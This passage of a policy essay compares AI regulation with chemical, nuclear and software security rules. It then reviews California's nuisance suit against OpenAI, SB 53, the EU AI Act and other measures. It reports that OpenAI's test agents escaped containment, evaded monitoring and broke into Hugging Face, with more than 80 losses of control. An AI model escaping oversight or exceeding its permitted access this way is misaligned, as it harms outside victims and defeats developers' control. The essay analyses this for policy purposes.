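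On September 29, President Trump announced a much looser arrangement. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the auditors' reports. The companies were already doing some of this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it.

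Using outside auditors is better than having companies check only themselves. But each company will hire its own auditors, as bond sellers hired their own rating agencies, and the accord does not penalize a company that ignores the results. The accord also depends on executives and boards acting on what they learn. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, more reports might not have prevented the July attack.

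Basu also reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

Others want Congress to do so now. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. The letter asked for binding government safety standards, independent audits of the models, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). ARI thus wants the government both to protect AI developers as critical infrastructure and to stop them from writing their own rules. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for a law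 that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The accord is also weaker than what some of the companies say they want. The head of Google's AI laboratory proposed keeping models that fail a safety test off the American market. Two and a half months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the accord, a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

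## Industries regulated as both targets and sources

A government can regulate AI developers more strictly while still protecting them. American law already treats chemical plants and nuclear reactors both as possible targets for terrorists and as possible sources of accidents that could kill people nearby. Someone could therefore object that we don't have to choose between seeing AI developers as victims and seeing them as sources of hazard. Officials can warn a developer about hackers and regulate what it builds without deciding which role matters more.

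The objection is legally correct, and the four-step argument allows for it, because its conclusion is only that cooperation alone produces too little safety. But an industry can face both kinds of rule on paper and still get much more of one than the other. The two can also affect each other. A security rule, for example, may give a company a reason to keep less of a dangerous material, or give officials an excuse not to ask for that reduction.

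### Guards or safer chemicals

After September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists would blow up a tank of chlorine or ammonia near a city. A plant could keep attackers away from the tank with guards and fences, or it could use a safer chemical, store less of the dangerous one, or change its process. Engineers call the second approach inherently safer technology. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described both approaches to Congress. It also described a third, restricting information about the plants, which would be cheaper but would make their owners less accountable.

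Switching to a safer chemical protects a plant's neighbors from accidents as well as attacks, while a fence does nothing to prevent accidents. This was debated at a June 2006 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Inherently Safer Technology in the Context of Chemical Site Security* (2009). Joe Biden, then a senator, described a water treatment plant in Wilmington, Delaware, that had switched from chlorine gas to bleach for $160,000. The switch ended a threat to 560,000 people, and Biden said the plant no longer needed guards or fences. Barack Obama, also a senator, cited a survey of nearly 300 facilities that had made similar changes. Of these, 87 percent had spent less than $1 million, and about a third expected to save money or become more profitable. But the survey covered only facilities that had switched, so it probably understates the cost for the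 rest.

Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the committee, called safer technology an old environmental cause unrelated to security. Senator George Voinovich pointed to the industry's own Responsible Care program and argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not even require plants to analyze safer technology, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) should not either. Biden replied that the EPA's rules dealt with plants running as intended, not with terrorists. Each agency's rules could thus become a reason for the other to leave the chemicals alone.

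Dennis Hendershot, a chemical engineer, raised more practical objections. A plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, which moves the danger onto the roads. A substitute can also have hazards of its own. The refrigerants called CFCs seemed safer because they were not flammable or acutely toxic, but they turned out to damage the environment. And some dangerous technologies are worth keeping and guarding. Hendershot said that air travel cannot be made inherently safe but is still the safest way to travel.

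These are good reasons not to impose one safer process on every plant, but they are weaker objections to requiring companies to look for alternatives and adopt the practicable ones, which is roughly what the supporters wanted.

The Wilmington case also depends on who pays for the guards. If they cost the plant $40,000 a year, the switch would pay for itself in four years. But if the government supplied them for free, the plant would save nothing by switching, and its managers might well keep the gas.

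### The anti-terrorism standards

Later in 2006, Congress passed a law on security at chemical plants, which led to the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The law did not require plants to consider safer technology, according to a second report from the Congressional Research Service (2006). A company that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them to DHS. If officials judged the plant high-risk, it had to assess its weak points and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards. The department could inspect a plant, fine it, or eventually close it.

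The department could not tell a plant how to meet the standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2021), officials had to reject a plan that fell short, but they could not reject one "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure". Voinovich had proposed a similar limit in 2006, which would have barred rejecting a plan solely because it lacked safer technology. A plant could comply by switching to a safer chemical, but officials could not require it to.

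The program seems to have reduced the hazard anyway. DHS officials told Congress that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of the listed chemicals. Owners had to pay for their own security but could leave the program if they held little enough of a chemical, so they had a reason to cut their holdings. Some may have moved the hazard elsewhere or already planned the change. Still, a security rule can make a site less dangerous if the operator pays for the security.

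The program ended in July 2023 because Congress let its authority expire. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate never took up the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul, who has since held up the cyber information-sharing law, blocked it. According to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency can no longer inspect plants, require them to report their chemicals or make them follow their security plans. It still offers voluntary help. Kelly Murray, then CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory program of this kind.

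### The EPA's changing accident rules

The EPA has had separate rules on chemical accidents since 1996. A facility with more than a set amount of a listed substance must work out its worst possible release, review its past accidents, prepare with local emergency services and send the agency a plan. If a release could reach the public, the facility must also run an accident prevention program. The rules are strictest for complex plants such as refineries.

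Recent administrations have repeatedly rewritten these rules. The Obama administration added requirements in January 2017, including an analysis of safer technology at some plants. The first Trump administration removed most of the new prevention requirements in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and expanded many of them in 2024. In February 2026 the EPA proposed cutting them back again. Industry, states and environmental groups have sued over each version, and most of those cases are pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

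EPA's proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), estimates that the changes would save industry about $235 million to $240 million a year. About $169 million of that would come from no longer requiring plants to implement safer technologies. The agency wants to drop requirements where no specific data show that they reduce accidents. Such data are hard to get when serious accidents are rare and the rules change every few years.

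Earthjustice, an environmental law group, opposes the cuts. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, it counts more than 2,800 incidents at covered facilities since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage. The property damage averages roughly $300 million a year, so requirements that cost $240 million a year would have to prevent almost 80 percent of it to pay for themselves on property alone. The case for them therefore rests on preventing deaths and injuries and reducing the chance of a much worse disaster.

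The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of 2026. Earthjustice still called the cuts a proposal in late September, and no final rule seems to have followed, so the 2024 rule formally remains in place.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the small town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and schools.

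Both sets of rules were in force, but neither dealt with the danger. The anti-terrorism standards listed ammonium nitrate fertilizer mainly because terrorists might steal it to make bombs. The company held far more than the reporting threshold but never reported to DHS, which did not know about the plant. It had told Texas officials how much it stored, but nobody passed this on. The EPA's accident rules covered the plant only for its tanks of ammonia, because ammonium nitrate is not on the agency's list. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, later recommended adding it, but no later version of the rules has done so.

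If the company had reported to DHS, it might have had to install better locks and cameras. Whether these would have helped depends on how the fire began. In 2016, federal arson investigators concluded that someone had set it deliberately, but the Chemical Safety Board did not determine a cause. The company kept the fertilizer in wooden bins in a wooden building with no sprinklers. Fireproof storage, or less fertilizer near the town, would have protected people whether the cause was arson or faulty wiring.

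Industry groups nevertheless used the arson finding to argue against the EPA's 2017 accident rule, which the Obama administration had begun work on because of the disaster at West. They said a crime had caused the disaster, and the EPA agreed to reconsider the rule partly for that reason. An AI developer could make the same argument after a break-in, blaming the hacker for harm that a less dangerous model could not have caused.

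The company could not pay for the damage. It had $1 million of liability insurance, while insured losses came to about $230 million.

### One regulator for reactors

A nuclear power plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the license conditions cover both accidents and sabotage. The NRC checks the plant's cooling pumps, decides what kind of armed attack the plant must be able to repel, and stages a mock attack there at least once every three years. Plants must also check that security measures do not make accidents worse. For example, a locked door could keep operators from reaching a valve.

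Fear of attack has also changed how companies design reactors. Since 2009, designers of new reactors have had to study what would happen if a large airliner crashed into the plant, and include features that would keep the fuel cool or the radiation contained. Congress refused to require something similar of chemical plants. The NRC can impose this rule on reactors because nobody may build or run one without its permission.

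The nuclear system would not fully suit AI. Reactor owners do not have to defend their plants against foreign governments, because under the rules that is the military's job. AI developers cannot leave this defense to the military, because foreign governments are among their most likely attackers and hackers can reach their systems without getting past armed forces. The NRC's rules may also change, since President Trump ordered the agency in May 2025 to rewrite most of them, including those on security.

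Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it after critics complained that promotion had weakened its safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency for AI to help companies get financing and faster permits. If that agency also had to decide whether the companies' models were safe, it would have a similar conflict.

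### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost

In the 1950s, companies said they would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry can owe to the public. In its present form, the Act pays for damage in three stages:

1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owner of every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly payments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, this comes to $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can bring the total, with the insurance, to about $16.3 billion.
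3. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more under the Act. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, and could ask either the industry or taxpayers to pay.

If a nuclear accident does $6.5 billion of damage, insurance pays $500 million and reactor owners pay the remaining $6 billion over three years, or about $63 million per reactor. A careful owner pays as much per reactor as the one that caused the accident. Owners therefore have a reason to watch one another, which they do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but little extra reason to be careful themselves. An owner's main financial reason to be careful is the chance of losing its reactor or its license.

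The amounts reflect the latest inflation adjustment, in 2023, and an increase in the required insurance in 2024. Congress also extended the Act in 2024, until the end of 2065. No accident has yet required the second stage. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the limit of the first stage. A worse accident could use up all the money. The Japanese government puts the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including cleanup, at well over $100 billion.

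The Act is a liability shield, but the public gets more in return than it would have from the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported. Victims of a serious reactor accident do not have to prove that the owner was negligent, and money is available to compensate them. The owner also had to satisfy a regulator before starting the reactor, whereas the Illinois bill would have required no such approval.

A similar pool for AI would have few members. Five developers contributing $158 million each would raise $790 million. They would need to contribute $3 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15 billion. The largest companies could afford that, but $15 billion would still cover less than 1 percent of the $2 trillion disaster in the earlier example.

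### Microsoft and the software liability plan

Software companies usually make their customers accept contracts that rule out most claims for damage. President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed that Congress pass a law to stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability, while protecting from liability those that followed good security practices when they wrote their software. The reasoning was that a vendor can fix a flaw once for thousands of customers who would otherwise each have to defend themselves against it.

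A few months later, hackers with links to China attacked the government through Microsoft. They obtained a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge logins to the company's email service. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the Secretary of Commerce, at 22 organizations. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, investigated the attack and reported in April 2024 that it was preventable. The board held Microsoft responsible for making the crime easier, even though the company was the victim, and found that its "security culture was inadequate". Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic system to replace them. It also left an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected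 for months.

Microsoft accepted the board's findings and promised to tie part of its executives' pay to security. Its dependence on government customers and its public embarrassment may have had some effect, but the board had no legal power to fine the company, order changes, or enforce the promise.

The government has since moved away from this policy. Congress has not passed the liability law. In January 2025, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the review board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. That June, President Trump canceled a Biden order that would have made federal software suppliers submit evidence of secure development. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement that suppliers attest to their practices and let each agency decide what to ask for.

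### RAND's comparison of security rules

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND looked for lessons for AI in American security programs, including those for the chemical and nuclear industries, electricity, medical records, payment cards and government contractors. They found that overseers generally set up such programs because they thought companies would not spend enough on security by themselves. In the chemical and nuclear industries, the concern was that a security failure could hurt outsiders more than the company.

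The programs worked less well when they lacked a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or a means of enforcement. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress authorized penalties in 2005. The office that enforces medical privacy lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches increased. DHS went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

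Mitch and colleagues then compared four options for AI developers:

| Option | Who must take part | Expected security | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
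| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgments, since the researchers had too little public data to determine which existing programs had produced the best security. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. But the table gives some support to the claim that cooperation alone achieves too little, even for security, where a developer's interests are closest to the public's.

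All four options mainly aim to protect models from theft, misuse and tampering. The strictest would be roughly equivalent to the anti-terrorism standards that once applied to chemical plants, but would add regular audits and government hackers to test the defenses. None of them addresses whether a developer should train or keep a dangerous model.

### Where guarding can replace reducing the danger

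Protecting a site can be an adequate substitute for eliminating the hazard when harm requires an intruder and the dangerous thing is worth keeping. A finished model sitting unused on a company's computers is a fairly good example. It harms nobody unless someone steals it, and society may lose less by securing it well than by giving up its future uses.

Guards and passwords cannot prevent all the harm a running model might do. OpenAI's agents broke out from the inside, so a stronger defense against outsiders would not have protected Hugging Face. The nearest equivalent of replacing chlorine with bleach might be to give test agents fewer abilities, delete a research model after testing, or leave detailed information about dangerous viruses out of the training data. Each of these has drawbacks, and some would make the model less useful, but developers that had to pay for their own security might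 still choose them more often, as the chemical plants apparently did.

Protection and hazard control can therefore coexist, as the false-choice objection holds. The NRC has done both for half a century, and the European Union now requires developers of the most capable models to secure those models and reduce their risks. But for the chemical industry, Congress passed only security rules in 2006 and then let them lapse. Twenty years after the Senate hearing, plant owners still do not know whether they will have to adopt safer technology.

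## Laws and lawsuits that treat developers as sources

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta argued that the way OpenAI develops and tests its models is a public nuisance, a claim governments have long brought against polluters, and asked a court in San Francisco to make the company change its practices. The suit depends entirely on OpenAI's own conduct, since nobody had attacked the company.

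Lawsuits mostly come after someone has been hurt. The European Union and several American states have rules meant to apply earlier, but these mainly cover models being prepared for public release, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

### Public nuisance, from smelters to AI tests

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something a community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Officials can ask a judge to end the nuisance, or "abate" it, even if no single victim has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. This makes the claim useful against pollution, which often does a little harm to a lot of people. In 1907, for example, the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against two Tennessee copper smelters whose sulfur fumes were killing forests and crops across the border.

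Governments have since tried to extend nuisance law from smoke to products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for houses decades earlier, despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

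The Hugging Face attack looks more like the smelter cases than the paint cases. OpenAI hadn't sold the agents to anyone, and it was running them on its own computers when they broke into someone else's. Bonta therefore avoids one of the main objections to nuisance suits against manufacturers.

Bonta still has to show harm to the public, and the July attack did limited damage, most of it to one company. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* addresses this by arguing that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. OpenAI could reply that the July incident was contained and followed by tighter controls, leaving no continuing condition for a judge to end. The dispute may depend on whether the later incidents show that the danger persists.

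### What California alleges and wants

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation before it sued, and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was obeying California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and of missing or ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. It also alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public it had strong safeguards while breaking its own internal policies, and that it then obstructed the state's investigation. The complaint describes what OpenAI handed over as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and some redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026,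 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI's own findings already support much of the first two accusations, including the sightings in late May and the monitoring system that nobody had applied to the tests. The third is harder to judge from outside because it depends on exactly what the company promised. The clearest evidence for the fourth is in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, and not every loss of control is a break-in. Bonta's complaint is roughly that outsiders can't tell how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

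California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, abate the nuisance, return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. If a judge instead counted each customer who had relied on a misleading promise, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

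The court order probably matters more than the penalties. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to cut its tests off from the internet and have someone outside the company verify that it did. Such an order would be close to regulation, but it would apply to only one company, and a court with no technical staff of its own would write it.

In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues, as one of the state's reasons for suing, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The comparison of AI developers to polluters centers on the same problem, that a company creates a hazard and others pay for it.

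Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the problem is common, but a defendant gains little in court by pointing out that others cause the same harm. The reply is a better argument for rules that cover the whole industry than for leaving OpenAI alone.

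No court seems to have ruled by early December. On November 22, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Other suits against developers

Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, joined by Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings against them, including a statement in Anthropic's November securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. That statement is close to an admission that Anthropic could not pay for the worst harm it might cause, although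 companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing.

The nonprofits have a harder task than Bonta. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it objects to, while the attorney general need not. The nonprofits also claim that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, which is much broader than claiming that one company ran one set of tests badly.

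At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT says to its users, including children and people considering suicide. Florida, the first to sue, filed a ten-count complaint that includes negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Product liability could matter for chatbot harms because in some states it allows victims to recover damages without proving carelessness. It would help Hugging Face less, because OpenAI had not sold the agents that harmed it.

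### What a victim has to prove

State officials can sue on the public's behalf, but a company that wants compensation has to bring its own case, usually for negligence. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, for example, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

The duty would be fairly easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people or property that their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. OpenAI could hardly say that nobody had foreseen this risk. Two years before the attack, the same article described a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then exploits a flaw in the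 company's containment and escapes the test.

Hugging Face would also have unusually good evidence of carelessness and causation, because OpenAI published it. A victim of a developer that disclosed less would have to get such facts through years of litigation.

The fourth requirement could be the hardest to meet. Negligence law readily compensates injuries and damaged property, but often not purely financial losses. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover in negligence for the customers they lost when residents moved away. Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of cleaning up, so its claim may depend on whether a court treats its compromised servers as damaged property.

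### Strict liability and dangerous activities

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a city. They consider how serious the danger is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it is worth to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify if models became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Models can now do this, and only a handful of companies build models that can.

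But courts are reluctant to add activities to the list, and the facts of the Hugging Face case may not persuade them to. Evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by isolating and monitoring its agents could help a victim prove negligence. The same evidence could weaken the argument for strict liability, because it makes the danger look less like one that persists despite reasonable care.

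Negligence and strict liability differ most when a developer has been careful but someone is harmed anyway. A negligence suit then fails, and the victim bears the loss. Strict liability would move that loss to the developer, which might respond by building fewer dangerous models as well as guarding them better.

### When a criminal comes between

Most of the danger from released models involves a customer who commits a crime, which makes lawsuits against developers harder to win under either rule. A court may decide that the crime was an "intervening cause", meaning it broke the connection between the developer's conduct and the harm.

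According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to find that a crime breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. AI developers publish long warnings about how criminals might misuse their models, so they would have trouble arguing that they could not have foreseen it. A jury would then decide whether their safeguards were good enough. But foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes use it to avoid results they consider unfair. States already disagree about when gun makers should be liable for shootings, and they could easily disagree about AI developers too.

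Victims can also have difficulty finding out what happened. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's. Hugging Face also needed OpenAI's help to identify its attacker, but once it knew, it faced no argument about a criminal coming between the developer and the harm.

### Ramakrishnan's qualified defense of negligence

Legal scholars have mostly favored replacing negligence with a stricter rule for AI. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A general-purpose model can act as a tool, a speaker or an agent in almost any field, so Ramakrishnan thinks it should be governed by negligence, the law's most general and flexible rule. Negligence also accounts better for benefits that the developer cannot charge for.

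Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and bring $3 billion in benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as users of software that it makes safer. Even with every reasonable precaution, the release would do $2 billion of harm, so society would gain $2 billion overall (1 + 3 − 2). Under strict liability, the developer would not release the model, because it would have to pay for all the harm and would lose $1 billion. Under negligence, a developer that had taken those precautions would owe nothing and would release it.

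The same rule can also allow releases that leave society worse off. If the model were worth only $0.5 billion to people who don't pay for it, society would lose $0.5 billion from its release, but the careful developer would still make $1 billion. A court could prevent this by treating the release itself as careless, although Weil doubts that courts would consider such a broad question.

The argument is weaker for accidents in testing. If developers had to pay whenever their agents escaped and hurt someone, they could avoid most of the cost by isolating the agents properly, without withholding anything useful from the public. They might also run fewer tests, which would be a loss if it left them knowing less about their models.

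Ramakrishnan qualifies this defense by asking courts to change negligence law in two ways. The first change would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The kind of harm Hugging Face suffered might then no longer be an obstacle to its claim, since breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it. The second change would let a victim take the case to a jury with no evidence of the developer's carelessness other than the model's behavior, so victims would depend less on records that the developer controls.

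Ramakrishnan shares the worry that fear of punishment discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. In its complaint, for example, California uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control against the company. Ramakrishnan thinks no change in liability would fix this problem, and concludes that the country urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce their risks.

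Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise see lawsuits as a supplement to regulation. A case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most settle before a judge explains what the law requires. But lawsuits also have some advantages, since fifty state court systems are harder for an industry to influence than one agency, and a court can consider precautions that no regulator had thought of. They recommend keeping both, and choosing regulation if only one is available.

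### Article 55 and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act already imposes several of these duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from hackers. The article therefore covers the developer both as a possible victim of theft and as a source of danger, and securing the model does not remove the duty to make it less harmful.

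Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. Reuters, citing a December 4 Bloomberg report, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month.

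Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the July attack. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the attack, which makes its case for the exemption fairly strong.

There are at least three arguments on the other side. Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were operating in those conditions once they reached Hugging Face. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, so a research version of a model already on sale might fall under the same duties.

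The argument about real-world conditions seems the weakest of these, because the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one. The last argument depends on technical details that OpenAI has not published. If the lawyers who favor a broad exemption are right, a developer could keep its most dangerous models out of the Act's reach by not selling them. Even if they are wrong, the Commission still has to deal with an attack that took place three weeks before it gained the power to issue fines.

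### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and goes further in regulating a developer's internal work. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers dangers from internal use of their models, including the danger that a model will get around the company's oversight. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of these internal risks.

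These provisions fit the Hugging Face attack better than most. OpenAI's framework had to address agents that evade oversight, and if OpenAI broke its own commitments, it may have broken the law. But SB 53 lets developers decide what to promise, so a vague framework is harder to violate. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which may help explain why the title page of Bonta's complaint instead cites the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can still rest on violations of other statutes.

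SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Hugging Face attack does not clearly qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking rather than escape, so the attack might fall into that category. The wording is unclear enough that a company could justify not reporting the attack if it preferred not to.

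SB 53 also would not have helped Australia learn sooner about the breach of its Medicare portal, because the law requires the developer to report to a California agency but not to notify the people its model has harmed.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature agreed to drop that ban. The Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have applied to the July attack.

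### The June restrictions and Warner's bill

None of these state laws lets an official stop a release. The federal government did so in June 2026 by using export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and OpenAI soon limited its release of GPT-5.6 as well. The controls were the strictest measures any American authority had taken against frontier models, and Congress had created the power behind them for a different purpose.

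The restrictions show that a government can act quickly when it treats a developer as a source of danger, but they also show the limits of controlling releases. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, especially whether foreigners may, but not how a company tests a model in its own data center. A few weeks after officials had held back two companies' products, agents running mostly on a model that was not for sale broke into Hugging Face.

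Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would replace some of this improvisation with a fixed procedure. The bill would give the government 21 days' access to a model, nine days less than the voluntary period under the June executive order, but no veto. Its main benefit is that a developer expecting a bad result could no longer decline the examination.

Even without a veto, officials could respond if examiners found something alarming, either by warning the companies most at risk or by using export controls, as they did in June. The bill could therefore lead to restrictions without setting any rules for them, leaving officials the kind of discretion that critics of the June measures objected to. If the 21 days depended on a planned release, the bill would also have done nothing about a model that OpenAI meant to keep internal.

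### Rules for release and accidents in testing

| Measure | Main duty or power | Could officials stop a release? | Application to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Yes, since August 2026 | Disputed because of the research exemption |
| **California SB 53** | Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Framework covers internal use; duty to report is unclear |
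| **New York RAISE Act** | Similar, with reports in 72 hours | No | Not yet in force |
| **Secure AI Act (bill)** | Give the government 21 days' access | No | None, if access depends on a planned release |
| **June 2026 restrictions** | Hold back particular models | Yes | None |

Release is a convenient time to regulate a model because it has a date, the developer has usually finished the model, and there is still time to keep it from the public. Officials also tend to picture AI accidents as following a release. When a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers about the attack, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, described OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had not released it, so a law that depends on release would not have covered it.

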